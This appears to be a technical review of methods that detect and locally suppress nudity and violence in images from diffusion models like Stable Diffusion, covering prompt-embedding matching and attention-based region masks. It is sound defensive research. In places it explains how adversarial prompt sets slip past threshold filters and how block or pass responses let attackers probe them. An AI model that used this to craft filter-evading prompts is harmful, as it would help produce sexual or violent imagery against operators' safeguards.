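# Finding and suppressing unsafe regions in diffusion-generated images from the meaning of the prompt

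## How a prompt steers a diffusion model, and where a safeguard can act

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts with a grid of random numbers and removes noise in many small passes until an image remains. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in most of the experiments described below, was trained on more than two billion pairs of images and captions. Its makers collected these pairs from the web and left in sexual and violent pictures. The model can therefore produce such pictures, sometimes from prompts that do not describe them.

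Concept erasure is any method that stops a model from producing a chosen concept. Localised suppression is concept erasure confined to the part of the image where the concept appears. Ideally, it would add clothes to a naked figure without changing the room, the lighting or the other people. The method has to recognise the concept from the prompt, locate it in the partly generated image, choose when to intervene, and replace it with something acceptable.

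### From prompt to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that Stable Diffusion uses. An encoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 512 × 512 pixel image has a latent of 64 × 64 locations, so each location represents a patch of about 8 × 8 pixels. Working on the latent takes far less computation than working on pixels.

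The denoiser sits between the encoder and the decoder. In older models it is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input and then expands it again. To train it, developers add a known amount of random noise ε to the latent of a real image and adjust the network to make the squared error of its noise prediction, ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖², small. Here z_t is the noisy latent at step t, c is the text embedding of the caption, and ε_θ is the network's prediction.

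A text encoder produces the text embedding. The encoder usually comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one vector for each. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the embedding has 77 token positions, each with a vector of 768 numbers.

To make a new image, the program needs no encoder. It fills the latent with random noise and runs the denoiser again and again. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, write one denoising step as

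z_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [ z_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(z_t, t, c) ]

where α_t and ᾱ_t are constants fixed in advance. The step subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise and rescales what is left. After the last step the decoder turns the latent into pixels. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, used 50 steps for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 28 for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, two newer models that have a transformer in place of the U-Net.

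The decoder does not use the prompt. Whatever the words contribute to the picture, they contribute during the denoising steps, through the predicted noise.

### How words reach places in the image

Inside the denoiser, layers called cross-attention connect text and image. Rombach and colleagues compute them as

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Each location in the image has a query vector, which is a row of Q. Each token has a key and a value, which are rows of K and V. Learned projections compute Q from the current state of the image, and K and V from the text embedding. The matrix QKᵀ/√d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, contains a score for each pair of location and token. The softmax turns the scores at each location into positive weights that add up to one, and the location receives the weighted average of the values.

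Suppose an image has two locations, left and right, and the prompt has three tokens, "bear", "and" and "bird". If the tokens' scores at the left location are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax raises e to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 11.11. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the scores at the right location are 0, 1 and 2, the weights there are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

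| Location | "bear" | "and" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Right | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Each row of this table gives the weights used to mix the token values at one location. If the three tokens carry the values 10, 0 and −10, the left location gets about 5.8 and the right about −5.8, so the text pushes the two locations in different directions. Each column is a cross-attention map, which shows how much weight one token has at each location. With 64 × 64 locations instead of two, the column for "bear" becomes a coarse picture of where the bear is. Because each row must add up to one, a location divides all its weight among the tokens even if none of them describes it, so a high weight does not prove that the object is there.

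*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) showed that the maps help control the image. Working with Google's Imagen model, the researchers generated a picture from the prompt "lemon cake", stored its attention maps, and imposed them while generating other cakes. The new cakes kept the original layout. When the researchers reused only the random starting noise, without the stored maps, the layout changed completely. They could also make a ball more or less fluffy by multiplying the map for the word "fluffy" by a constant. In one of their images, the maps for "bear" and "bird" showed that the arrangement was already settled in the early denoising steps, which matters for any method meant to change an object without moving everything around it.

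A real denoiser computes many such maps at every step, one for each of the parallel "heads" in each attention layer, so a method that uses a single map has to pick one or average them.

### Guidance, and the first safeguard built on it

Cross-attention alone ties the image to the prompt rather loosely. Practically every system strengthens the tie with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed. They trained one network both with and without a condition, by replacing the condition at random with a blank "null" token. At each sampling step the network then makes two predictions, and the sampler combines them:

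ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z)

Later papers mostly write this as ε(z) + s [ε(z, c) − ε(z)], with s = 1 + w. The term in brackets is the change the prompt makes to the predicted noise, and s amplifies it. If one entry of the predicted noise is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, then s = 7.5, the usual setting for Stable Diffusion 1.4, gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Stronger guidance improves individual samples but reduces variety.

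A direction computed from a description can also serve as something to move away from. The simplest version is the negative prompt, in which the prediction for an unwanted description takes the place of ε(z). Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, built a more selective version, known as SLD, and later sampling-time methods still measure themselves against it. SLD asks the network for a third prediction, conditioned on a text S that lists twenty terms from "hate" to "cruelty". The guided noise becomes

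ε(z) + s_g [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ], with γ = μ · [ε(z, S) − ε(z)]

where p is the user's prompt and s_g the ordinary guidance scale. The factor μ has a separate value for every entry of the latent. It is zero unless ε(z, p) − ε(z, S) falls below a threshold λ. Below the threshold it grows with the size of that difference, multiplied by a safety scale s_S, up to a cap of 1. (The printed formula has a maximum where the paper's explanation of the cap calls for a minimum.)

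The paper's medium setting uses λ = 0.01 and s_S = 1,000. Suppose that, for one entry, the unconditional prediction is 0, the prediction for the prompt is 0.10 and the prediction for the unsafe text is 0.12. Subtracting the unsafe text's prediction from the prompt's gives −0.02, which is below the threshold λ, so μ reaches its cap of 1. With s_g = 7.5, ordinary guidance would give 0.75, while SLD gives 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.12) = −0.15. If the prediction for the unsafe text is −0.05 in a neighbouring entry and the other two are unchanged, the difference is 0.15, so μ is zero and the guidance stays at 0.75.

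To limit the damage further, SLD lets the composition form first by applying no correction during a warm-up of up to 15 steps. It also uses a momentum term, which accumulates corrections that keep pointing in the same direction, even during the warm-up, and strengthens them later.

Schramowski and colleagues tested SLD on I2P, a set of prompts they gathered from real users. Two automatic classifiers judged 39 per cent of images from Stable Diffusion without a safeguard inappropriate. The four SLD settings, from weak to maximum, reduced this to 29, 19, 13 and 9 per cent. A plain negative prompt reduced it to 18 per cent. The last few points of reduction mean little, because the classifiers' false-positive rate was about as high as the result for the maximum setting. On prompts for nudity, the medium setting tended to produce a bikini, and the stronger settings tended to produce clothing more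 like a dress. The maximum setting has no warm-up and often changes the image about as much as a negative prompt does.

SLD tests each entry separately, but its formula doesn't represent a body, a weapon or any other object as a connected region, so the entries that pass may lie on the figure or on the wall behind it. Kil and colleagues attribute the problem to the unsafe text, which they say combines many kinds of harm into one direction, so that weak guidance fails to remove the concept and strong guidance also distorts harmless features. In *Detect-and-Guide*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly object to unnecessary changes across the whole image, so they keep the SLD idea but multiply the correction by a map of the detected region.

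### Four places to act

A safeguard can act on the prompt, on the model's weights, on the sampling process or on the finished image.

Screening the prompt takes little compute because it happens before any denoising, but a prompt's wording is a poor predictor of whether the image will be unsafe. A standard text scorer rated only 1.5 per cent of the I2P prompts as toxic, although the full set of prompts produced inappropriate images more than a third of the time. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, compared detectors at thresholds where each wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text classifier caught an average of 25 per cent of unsafe prompts across nudity and violence, while Latent Guard and GuardT2I, which work from text embeddings, each caught about 40 per cent.

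Changing the weights, by further training or by a direct algebraic edit, builds the safeguard into the model, which is useful when anyone can download the model and run it as they like. However, *When Safety Collides* (2026) reports that such changes may lower image quality for safe and unsafe prompts alike. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) compared nine defences and found that methods based on further training protected best when they had to cover several unsafe categories at once, but with a marked loss in performance. Direct edits and guidance during sampling let too much unsafe content through.

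Sampling-time methods leave the model's weights unchanged. Some, such as SLD, adjust the latent, the attention or the predicted noise while the image forms. Others only monitor the process. The detector in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* measures the difference between the denoiser's internal activations with and without the prompt at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, and stops the run if the difference suggests unsafe content. In the same comparison, it caught 95 per cent of unsafe prompts and cut the time spent on the runs it stopped by more than 60 per cent. The model evidently contains the information a safeguard needs well before the image is finished. However, because sampling-time methods don't change the weights, anyone who controls the software can leave them out.

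The same is true of a check on the finished image. Stable Diffusion shipped with a classifier that withholds pictures it labels unsafe, and Schramowski and colleagues found in 2022 that a public website, lexica.art, would generate images that this classifier blocks. A final check also saves no computation, because the service has already run every denoising step.

### Why not simply block the image?

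Most filters on prompts and finished images return either a complete picture or none. Zhang and colleagues object to this on two grounds.

False alarms are one problem. In earlier work, safety filters and nudity detectors reportedly flagged as many as 99 per cent of harmless images. That rate is extreme, and an operator can choose a less strict threshold, but even with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would refuse 50,000 of them. The errors are also concentrated among medical, artistic or historical requests that resemble forbidden ones. *OVERT* (2025) presents a benchmark of such harmless prompts, which image models are likely to refuse by mistake.

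The other reason is that a person testing a filter learns from each block or pass which side of its boundary the prompt lies on, and can keep trying prompts until one passes.

Localised suppression returns an image whether or not it detects unsafe content. A false alarm alters only a patch of the image, and a partly unsafe prompt still produces its safe parts. Someone probing the system no longer gets a plain yes or no, though a blurred patch or an unexpected dress probably still gives them some signal. If the method fails to find the unsafe region, it returns the unsafe image intact, whereas a block would have withheld it. The case for localised suppression therefore depends on how accurately a method can match, locate and time its intervention.

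### Prompt sets and measures

The evidence on that accuracy comes from a few shared tests. Some contain hostile prompts, written or optimised to obtain unsafe content despite a safeguard, and others contain indirect prompts, which lead to unsafe content without naming it. The sizes given for the four hostile nudity sets come from Kil and colleagues' experiments.

| Name | What it is |
|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 user-written prompts in seven categories of inappropriate content; many tests use only the 931 sexual ones |
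| Ring-A-Bell | Hostile prompts, here 79 for nudity; a violence version also exists |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1,000 hostile prompts for sexual content |
| UnlearnDiff | 142 nudity prompts for testing models after concept erasure |
| P4D | 151 nudity prompts from an automated tool for finding failures of safeguards |
| SneakyPrompt | Hostile sexual prompts, in a natural-language version and one with invented words |
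| MJA | Indirect prompts that rely on metaphor, in four categories |
| COCO | Everyday photographs with human-written captions, which serve as harmless prompts |
| NudeNet | A detector that finds and counts exposed body parts in an image |
| CLIP score | Similarity between the CLIP vectors of a prompt and an image; for harmless prompts, higher is better |
| FID | Fréchet inception distance, a statistical distance between two sets of images; lower means more alike |

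Researchers usually turn NudeNet counts into a removal rate, the percentage by which a safeguard reduces the count. In *Detect-and-Guide*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 1,070 exposed body parts on the sexual prompts of I2P without a safeguard and 207 with the strong setting of SLD, a removal rate of 81 per cent. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang and colleagues report 71 per cent for the same setting on the same 931 prompts. The two teams used different counting rules. *Detect-and-Guide* counted five classes of body part with a confidence threshold of 0.6, while the categories in *Disciplined Diffusion* include bellies and armpits. Removal rates are therefore safest to compare within one paper, though even there the count also falls when an image collapses into noise.

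## Matching a prompt's embedding to unsafe concepts

A safeguard that works from the prompt has to distinguish violent prompts such as "a man gets murdered" from nonviolent ones such as "a man gets kissed". The denoiser receives the prompt as a text embedding, so most methods look for the unsafe concept there. Some compare the whole prompt with a concept, while others compare each token. Some classify the prompt as safe or unsafe, while others alter the embedding before it reaches the denoiser.

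### Cosine similarity and a threshold

The simplest matcher encodes every phrase on a list of unsafe concepts, encodes the prompt with the same encoder, and computes the cosine similarity between the two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The filter blocks the prompt if its similarity to any listed concept exceeds a threshold. Zhang and colleagues call this pairwise matching, because a single prompt-concept pair is enough to block it.

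Suppose the filter blocks any prompt whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.80 with that of "nudity". A prompt 36 degrees away has a similarity of 0.81 and is blocked, while one at 37.5 degrees has a similarity of 0.79 and passes. The denoiser has no such cut-off, so prompts with nearby embeddings will often give similar pictures even if the filter blocks only one of them. An attacker therefore needs only a small change of wording that brings the similarity just under the threshold and keeps the intended content.

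Cosine similarity on raw CLIP embeddings works poorly even on prompts not designed to evade it. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, where chance is 0.5. Cosine similarity reached 0.70 on prompts that named a listed concept, 0.59 when a synonym replaced the concept, and 0.50 when optimised nonsense text replaced it. On I2P prompts mixed with harmless COCO captions it scored 0.30, which means the harmless captions tended to be closer to the unsafe concepts than the I2P prompts were. A prompt's embedding also reflects its subject, setting and style, so one unsafe word can have little effect on it.

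### Learning the comparison

Liu and colleagues trained a small network on top of the frozen CLIP encoder. It uses cross-attention, with queries from the concept and keys and values from the prompt's tokens. For the concept "murder", the network can give most of the weight to "murdered" and very little to "a man gets". It then compares the resulting prompt vector with a vector for the concept, and blocks the prompt if the two are close enough for any concept on the list.

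Contrastive training pulls together the embeddings of a concept and a prompt containing it, and pushes other pairs apart. A language model wrote the prompts, including a safe counterpart for each unsafe one. The AUC rose to 0.99 for named concepts and 0.91 for both synonyms and optimised text. Without the safe counterparts, the AUC for synonyms fell to 0.61, barely better than raw CLIP. Evidently the network needs near-identical safe sentences to learn which part of a sentence makes it unsafe.

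An operator can add a concept to the list without retraining. On 145 concepts absent from the network's training data, the AUC stayed above 0.91. Concept matching was 79 and 70 per cent accurate on two outside prompt sets, compared with 74 and 65 per cent for a classifier with the same architecture trained to label prompts safe or unsafe directly. *SafeGuider* (2025) still classifies prompts directly. Its recogniser uses only the vector at the end-of-text token, where CLIP summarises the whole prompt, and its developers built it from 19,860 such vectors from harmless and hostile prompts.

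### Comparing a prompt with whole sets

Latent Guard blocks a prompt if it matches a single concept. The retrieval stage of Disciplined Diffusion (Zhang et al., May 2026) instead compares the prompt with groups of harmful and benign examples.

The system starts from the frozen CLIP embedding h of the prompt. A small projection network g maps h to a refined embedding z = g(h), in which harmful and benign prompts should lie further apart. The system also keeps a concept bank of example prompts embedded in the same way, each with a label such as "violence", "sexual content" or "benign". It retrieves the K harmful and K benign entries closest to z and reduces each group to a single number, d_mal for the harmful entries and d_ben for the benign ones.

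These numbers combine the cosine similarities within each group. One simple choice is one minus their average, so a smaller number means a closer group. The table applies this to two invented cases with K = 3.

| Prompt | Similarity to harmful neighbours | Similarity to benign neighbours | d_mal | d_ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with one suggestive word | 0.62, 0.15, 0.13 | 0.45, 0.44, 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
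| Hostile, reworded to pass a filter | 0.58, 0.56, 0.54 | 0.30, 0.28, 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

A pairwise filter with a threshold of 0.60 wrongly blocks the harmless prompt because of one close match and passes the hostile prompt because no single match is close enough. The set-level numbers place each prompt nearer to the right group. Zhang and colleagues give a real example of a harmless prompt with a close unsafe match, a prompt about a man licking a woman's hair. Its nearest neighbour in the bank is an explicit concept, because of the word "licking", but the wider set of neighbours shows that the prompt is acceptable.

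The projection network learns from prompts with safe or unsafe labels, while CLIP stays fixed. For a harmful prompt the loss is

L = −log [ e^(−d_mal/T) / (e^(−d_mal/T) + e^(−d_ben/T)) ]

where the temperature T controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. With T = 0.1, the hostile prompt in the table has a loss of about 0.06. If its two distances were swapped, the loss would be 2.86 and training would push the prompt towards the harmful examples. For benign prompts the two distances change places in the formula. (The paper calls d_mal and d_ben distances but also says that they add up cosine similarities. The loss does what the text describes only if smaller means closer.)

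A second small network, the classifier, takes d_mal and d_ben and produces a number u, which a sigmoid turns into a safety score s = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues train it with the label 1 for benign prompts and 0 for malicious ones, so a higher score should mean a safer prompt. If the score marks the prompt as unsafe, the system combines the harmful neighbours z_k into a reference embedding:

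r = Σ w_k z_k, with w_k proportional to exp(cos(z, z_k)/γ)

The weights add up to one. For three neighbours with similarities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, γ = 0.1 gives weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so r is almost a copy of the closest neighbour. With γ = 1 the weights are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The next stage uses r to find the unsafe region in a provisional image.

Retrieval takes one matrix multiplication over the stored embeddings, which runs in milliseconds on a graphics processor. An operator can add entries to the bank by encoding them, without retraining either network, but the old projection may not separate a new kind of harm from benign prompts.

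### What the experiments say about retrieval

Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold on the safety score from 0.05 to 0.25 on four sets of unsafe prompts. The system flagged 91 to 99 per cent of the prompts at every setting. The flag rate on I2P fell from 98 per cent at a threshold of 0.05 to 91 per cent at 0.25, but it stayed at or above 98 per cent on the two SneakyPrompt sets.

The direction of that change contradicts the paper's rule. Under that rule, a prompt is unsafe if s is below the threshold, so raising the threshold can only flag more prompts. But according to the discussion of the experiment, a lower threshold flags more, and the I2P figures show the same pattern. The hair example is also reversed, since its score falls below the threshold but the system leaves the prompt alone. Most likely the experiments used a score that rises with harm, although the equations define one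 that rises with safety. At the recommended threshold of 0.05, a system rebuilt from the printed rule would flag only prompts that the classifier rates as almost certainly malicious, while one using a harm score would flag any prompt with even slight signs of harm.

All four sets consist of unsafe prompts, so the flag rates also don't show how often the detector flags harmless ones. A rule that flagged everything would score 100 per cent on these sets, so a rate of 99 per cent could reflect either good discrimination or a very low threshold for flagging.

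Results on SneakyPrompt were best when the number of neighbours, K, was near 11. For one explicit prompt, similarity fell from 0.59 for the closest concept to about 0.2 for the eleventh. The safety score was unreliable with three neighbours or fewer. With 20 or more, the search brought in concepts with similarities of only 0.07 to 0.17, which overlapped with harmless content. The paper links the value of 11 to the number of dimensions that unsafe content occupies in the embedding space, but describes the choice as empirical. A bank with more or fewer entries per concept might well need a different value.

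When the team removed the projection network and searched the bank with raw CLIP embeddings, the nudity removal rate on SneakyPrompt fell from 92.8 to 83.2 per cent. The projection clearly helps, though the rest of the system still works fairly well without it. Another variant, which used retrieval alone and blocked every flagged prompt, removed only 74.5 per cent of nudity. This result is hard to reconcile with the flag rates. If the system flags at least 98 per cent of SneakyPrompt prompts, blocking them should remove nearly all the nudity, unless the few that pass contain a quarter of it. The two experiments probably used different settings.

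### Altering the embedding

Other methods use what they find in the embedding to change it before it reaches the denoiser. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) alters only the tokens that seem to carry the unsafe concept. *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds the same learned shift to every prompt's embedding. *DTVI* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2026) also changes every prompt's embedding, but by an amount that depends on the prompt's content.

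| Method | What it compares | What it learns | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine filter | The prompt and each concept | Nothing | Block or pass |
| Latent Guard | Each concept and the prompt tokens relevant to it | A cross-attention network | Block or pass |
| Disciplined Diffusion | The prompt and its harmful and benign neighbours | A projection network and a classifier | A safety score and the reference embedding r |
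| SAFREE | The prompt without one token, and a subspace of unsafe concepts | Nothing | An embedding with some tokens changed |
| Safe-region embeddings | Nothing while in use | One shift | A shifted embedding |
| DTVI, text stage | Every token and a direction for each category of harm | Directions and average differences | A changed embedding |

**SAFREE** uses the embeddings of the unsafe concepts as the columns of a matrix C. All weighted sums of these columns form a subspace of the embedding space. The projection matrix P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ extracts the part of a vector that lies in this subspace, and I − P, where I is the identity matrix, extracts the rest.

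SAFREE leaves out one token at a time, averages the embeddings of the others, and measures the length of the part of this average outside the subspace of unsafe concepts. It flags the token if this length is more than 1 per cent above the average length found by leaving out each of the other tokens, since this means the token was pulling the prompt towards the unsafe concepts.

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate stands for the unsafe concept and the second for everything else. The embeddings are (0, 1.0) for "man", (0.1, 0.9) for "gets" and (1.0, 0.2) for "killed". An embedding's length outside the subspace is then its second coordinate. The average length is 0.55 without "man", 0.60 without "gets" and 0.95 without "killed". Only 0.95 is above the average of the other two figures, so SAFREE flags "killed". Removing the unsafe part of its embedding leaves (0, 0.2).

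The full method also projects the flagged token onto the space spanned by the averaged prompts, so the result still resembles ordinary input. Yoon and colleagues found that replacing flagged tokens with an empty embedding also blocked many attacks, but it lowered image quality because the gaps disrupted the prompt's structure.

SAFREE compares each token with the rest of its prompt. A harmless prompt can easily contain a token 1 per cent above the average, and a prompt whose unsafe meaning is spread evenly may contain none. *PurifyGen* (2025) avoids the fixed margin by adding a second subspace of clean concepts, such as modesty. It treats a token as risky if the token is at least as close to the unsafe subspace as to the clean one.

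*InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, keeps SAFREE's leave-one-out test but replaces its abrupt threshold with a smooth blend of the original and projected embeddings. The paper's objection to the abrupt threshold is that a token scoring just below it keeps its full unsafe meaning, while one just above it may lose harmless meaning. In the blend, a token exactly at the threshold gets half of each embedding, and the projected share rises with the score. Before this step, a separate classifier predicts a level for each kind of risk. If it flags the prompt, the method removes the directions for every kind with a level above zero. A prompt flagged for gore therefore also loses its components along the pornography directions if its predicted level for pornography is above zero.

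**Safe-region embeddings.** Li and colleagues argue that nobody can list every unsafe word, so their method learns one shift d and adds it, multiplied by a strength β, to the embedding of every prompt. They first tried subtracting the embedding of "a person" from that of "a person wearing clothes", but adding the difference to a prompt also changed much else in the picture.

They therefore let the denoiser define the direction. During training, they give it an unsafe base prompt c with the shift added, and adjust d so that the predicted noise approaches

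ε(z) − w [ε(z, c_o) − ε(z)]

where c_o names the unwanted concepts and w sets the strength. This is ordinary guidance with the sign reversed. The shift therefore reflects what the words do to the image, while the cosine filter and SAFREE rely only on how words relate to one another in CLIP.

An unconstrained shift for all 77 token positions would contain 59,136 numbers, and it distorted the images. Li and colleagues instead use the product of a column of 77 numbers and a row of 768, so training adjusts only 845 numbers. Every position moves along the same line, by its own amount. This shift reduced the share of inappropriate images on I2P from 40 to 12 per cent. The method has no detector that a prompt could evade, but it applies the same shift to harmless prompts as to unsafe ones.

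**DTVI's text stage.** Tan and colleagues argue that changing single tokens misses much of the unsafe meaning, because the text encoder mixes information across the whole prompt. They train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates groups with flat boundaries, on the embeddings of unsafe prompts in several categories. The vectors perpendicular to those boundaries give one direction w_c for each category. The method removes part of the prompt embedding X along each direction:

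X′ = X − λ Σ (X w_c) w_cᵀ

X w_c contains one number for each token, so the tokens that point most strongly along the direction w_c change most. Because the classifier is trained only on unsafe prompts, these directions separate one kind of harm from another but don't directly separate harm from safety. A second step adds that contrast by subtracting the average difference between paired prompts such as "a naked woman" and "a clothed woman". The method then caps the total change at 10 per cent of the size of X. If X has size 100 and the two steps would produce a change of size 25, the method scales the change down to 10.

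Tan and colleagues deliberately avoid first deciding whether a prompt is unsafe, because a method that relies on that decision gives no protection when it is wrong. As a result, their method does some damage to harmless prompts, and the cap controls how much. As they loosened the cap, the complete method's defence success rate (the percentage reduction in unsafe images) rose from 68 to 93 per cent, while FID worsened from 15 to 28.

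The text stage changes every prompt, so it cannot miss one, but on its own it left much of the unsafe content in place. Its success rate on three sets of prompts for sexual content averaged 54 per cent, with 80 per cent on I2P, 56 per cent on MMA-Diffusion and 27 per cent on P4D. Adding a second stage that acts inside the denoiser raised the average to 93 per cent.

### When the words give no sign

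All these methods except the safe-region shift look for harm by comparing text embeddings. This works when the prompt states the harm openly. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, matching against a small list of keywords detected 92.9 per cent of the benchmark's risky prompts.

Unsafe prompts from real users are harder for Latent Guard to detect. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* reports that it caught 52 per cent of the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts and 56 per cent of those from MMA-Diffusion and P4D, but only 20 per cent of the I2P nudity prompts, again with 5 per cent false alarms. It probably does better on the attacks because many of them search for text whose embedding resembles that of the forbidden concept, which is what Latent Guard checks for. Many I2P prompts neither name nudity nor imitate an explicit prompt.

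Some prompts without explicit words produce nudity because of their artistic framing. Zhang and colleagues show I2P images in which classical or mythological styles had this effect, and Tan and colleagues give the example "a woman, renaissance style, art". Even "a beautiful woman" can produce a nude. The encoder correctly places such prompts near portraits and paintings. The link to nudity comes from the denoiser's training images, and the same words may give a clothed figure from one random starting grid and a nude from another. A matcher can learn that "renaissance" is risky if its training prompts are labeled according to the resulting images, but it will then also flag harmless requests for Renaissance paintings.

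Metaphor causes a different problem. A prompt for a man asleep in a pool of red paint may have no token close to "corpse" or "blood", although the picture could easily look like a murder scene. SAFREE's test may then find no token that stands out. Comparing the whole prompt with a bank is more likely to catch it, provided the bank contains similar descriptions.

Words whose meaning depends on context cause the opposite error. On 1,600 harmless prompts from *OVERT* that closely resemble unsafe ones, Latent Guard wrongly flagged 16 per cent with Stable Diffusion 1.4, GuardT2I 33 per cent and a plain text classifier 38 per cent. The detector that reads the denoiser's activations flagged 5 per cent. The hair example suggests that set-level matching might do better than Latent Guard here, but it is only one example.

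Liu and colleagues measured the effect of leaving concepts off the list. With all 578 concepts, Latent Guard correctly classified 79 per cent of prompts in Unsafe Diffusion, an outside test set. Accuracy fell to 60 per cent with a random half of the list and to 55 per cent with a tenth. Learned matching extends to synonyms of a listed concept but evidently not to whole neighbouring topics. *InGuard* uses 34 entries, ten of which are the English and Chinese names of five cartoon characters, and its developers acknowledge that the method depends on what the list covers. They also expect subtle or implicit content to get past the text stage, so they check the latent partway through denoising. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise uses intermediate images to decide how to adjust the text embedding during sampling.

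Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, offer direct evidence that the denoiser's predictions reveal more about a prompt than its wording does. At each denoising step, they measured the distance between the noise predicted for the user's prompt and the noise predicted for a description of the unwanted concept. Adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, which can look like strings of random words, gave smaller distances than harmless prompts throughout the process.

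## Finding the region from attention between text and image

Once a method has an unsafe concept to look for, it has to find where that concept is forming in the unfinished image. The denoiser's cross-attention maps are a natural starting point because each one already shows roughly where a token influences the image.

Prompt-to-Prompt (Hertz and colleagues) used these maps to edit images, and *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) later used them to explain images a model had made. The method, DAAM, enlarges the maps from different layers to one size and adds them up over heads, layers and denoising steps to produce one heat map for each word of the prompt. A safeguard can't work quite like this because it needs the map while the image is still forming, and often for a concept that the user never wrote down.

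### From attention map to region mask

A region mask is a grid of weights that controls where an intervention applies. Kil and colleagues describe in detail the several small decisions involved in turning attention into such a grid for their method, Example-Based Spatial Guidance (EBSG).

The first step is to choose which cross-attention layers to use. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has them at several resolutions, including grids of 16 × 16, 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 locations. In *Detect-and-Guide* (DAG), Li and colleagues gave the layers adjustable weights, all starting at one. Training lowered the weights of the larger maps, so the team dropped the 64 × 64 layers as too noisy. EBSG also uses only the 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 layers.

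In each of these layers EBSG averages the maps over the attention heads. If the description of the concept has several tokens, it keeps the highest score at each location. It then combines the layers of equal size, enlarges both sizes to the 64 × 64 grid of the latent, and averages the two. Next it rescales the result A so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

a = (A − A_min) / (A_max − A_min)

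A threshold turns these scores into a mask. A hard mask is 1 wherever a exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. EBSG uses a soft mask,

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(a − β)))

where α = 10 sets the steepness and β is the threshold, and finishes with a slight blur. The table works through four locations with invented attention scores, leaving out the blur.

| | Wall | Floor | Arm | Torso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
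| Averaged attention A | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Rescaled score a | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Hard mask, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft mask, β = 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Soft mask, β = 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weight the mask gives the background depends heavily on the threshold β. Kil and colleagues note that this weight stays small but positive. With β = 0.10, their setting for text descriptions of nudity, it cannot fall below 0.27, so the mask is less than four times as strong on the figure as on an empty wall. The correction that the mask multiplies may also be weaker on the wall, but the mask alone doesn't protect the background.

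Rescaling also gives the map a peak when the picture contains no trace of the concept. If the averaged attention runs only from 0.10 to 0.14, the formula still stretches it to cover the range from 0 to 1, and some location gets full weight. EBSG makes an exception only if the map is practically constant, with a range of 10⁻⁸ or less, so it relies on a separate gate to decide whether the concept is present. DAG instead checks how much of the map has high values. Its maps for "a nude wall" have only a few values above 0.5.

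### Probing for a concept the prompt does not name

An indirect prompt may have no token for the unsafe concept, in which case none of its own attention maps is the right one for locating the unsafe region. *Growth Inhibitors for Suppressing Inappropriate Image Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that the prompt "Japan body" produced nude images more than 75 per cent of the time.

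Their solution is to supply the missing word themselves. They encode "nude" separately, pass the embedding through the layer's usual key projection, and compare the resulting keys K* with the queries Q of the image in progress:

M* = softmax(QK*ᵀ/√d)

Q is the same matrix that the layer uses for the user's prompt. The embedding of "nude" contains a start marker, the word and an end marker, so M* has a map for each. Chen and colleagues keep only the map for the word. They also got usable maps from synonyms of "nude", its capitalised form and the related noun.

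A probe is an embedding that a method supplies in this way only to compute a map. Its scores differ from ordinary cross-attention because the softmax runs only over the probe's own tokens. A high score for "nude" means that the word fits the location better than the markers around it do, and the user's words are not directly part of the comparison. Computing the map does not change the image. The probe's values affect the image only if the method later inserts them, as Chen and colleagues do when they suppress the concept. Detection can take little extra compute because the denoiser has already computed the image features. DAG stores those features during the normal pass and reuses the model's own projections.

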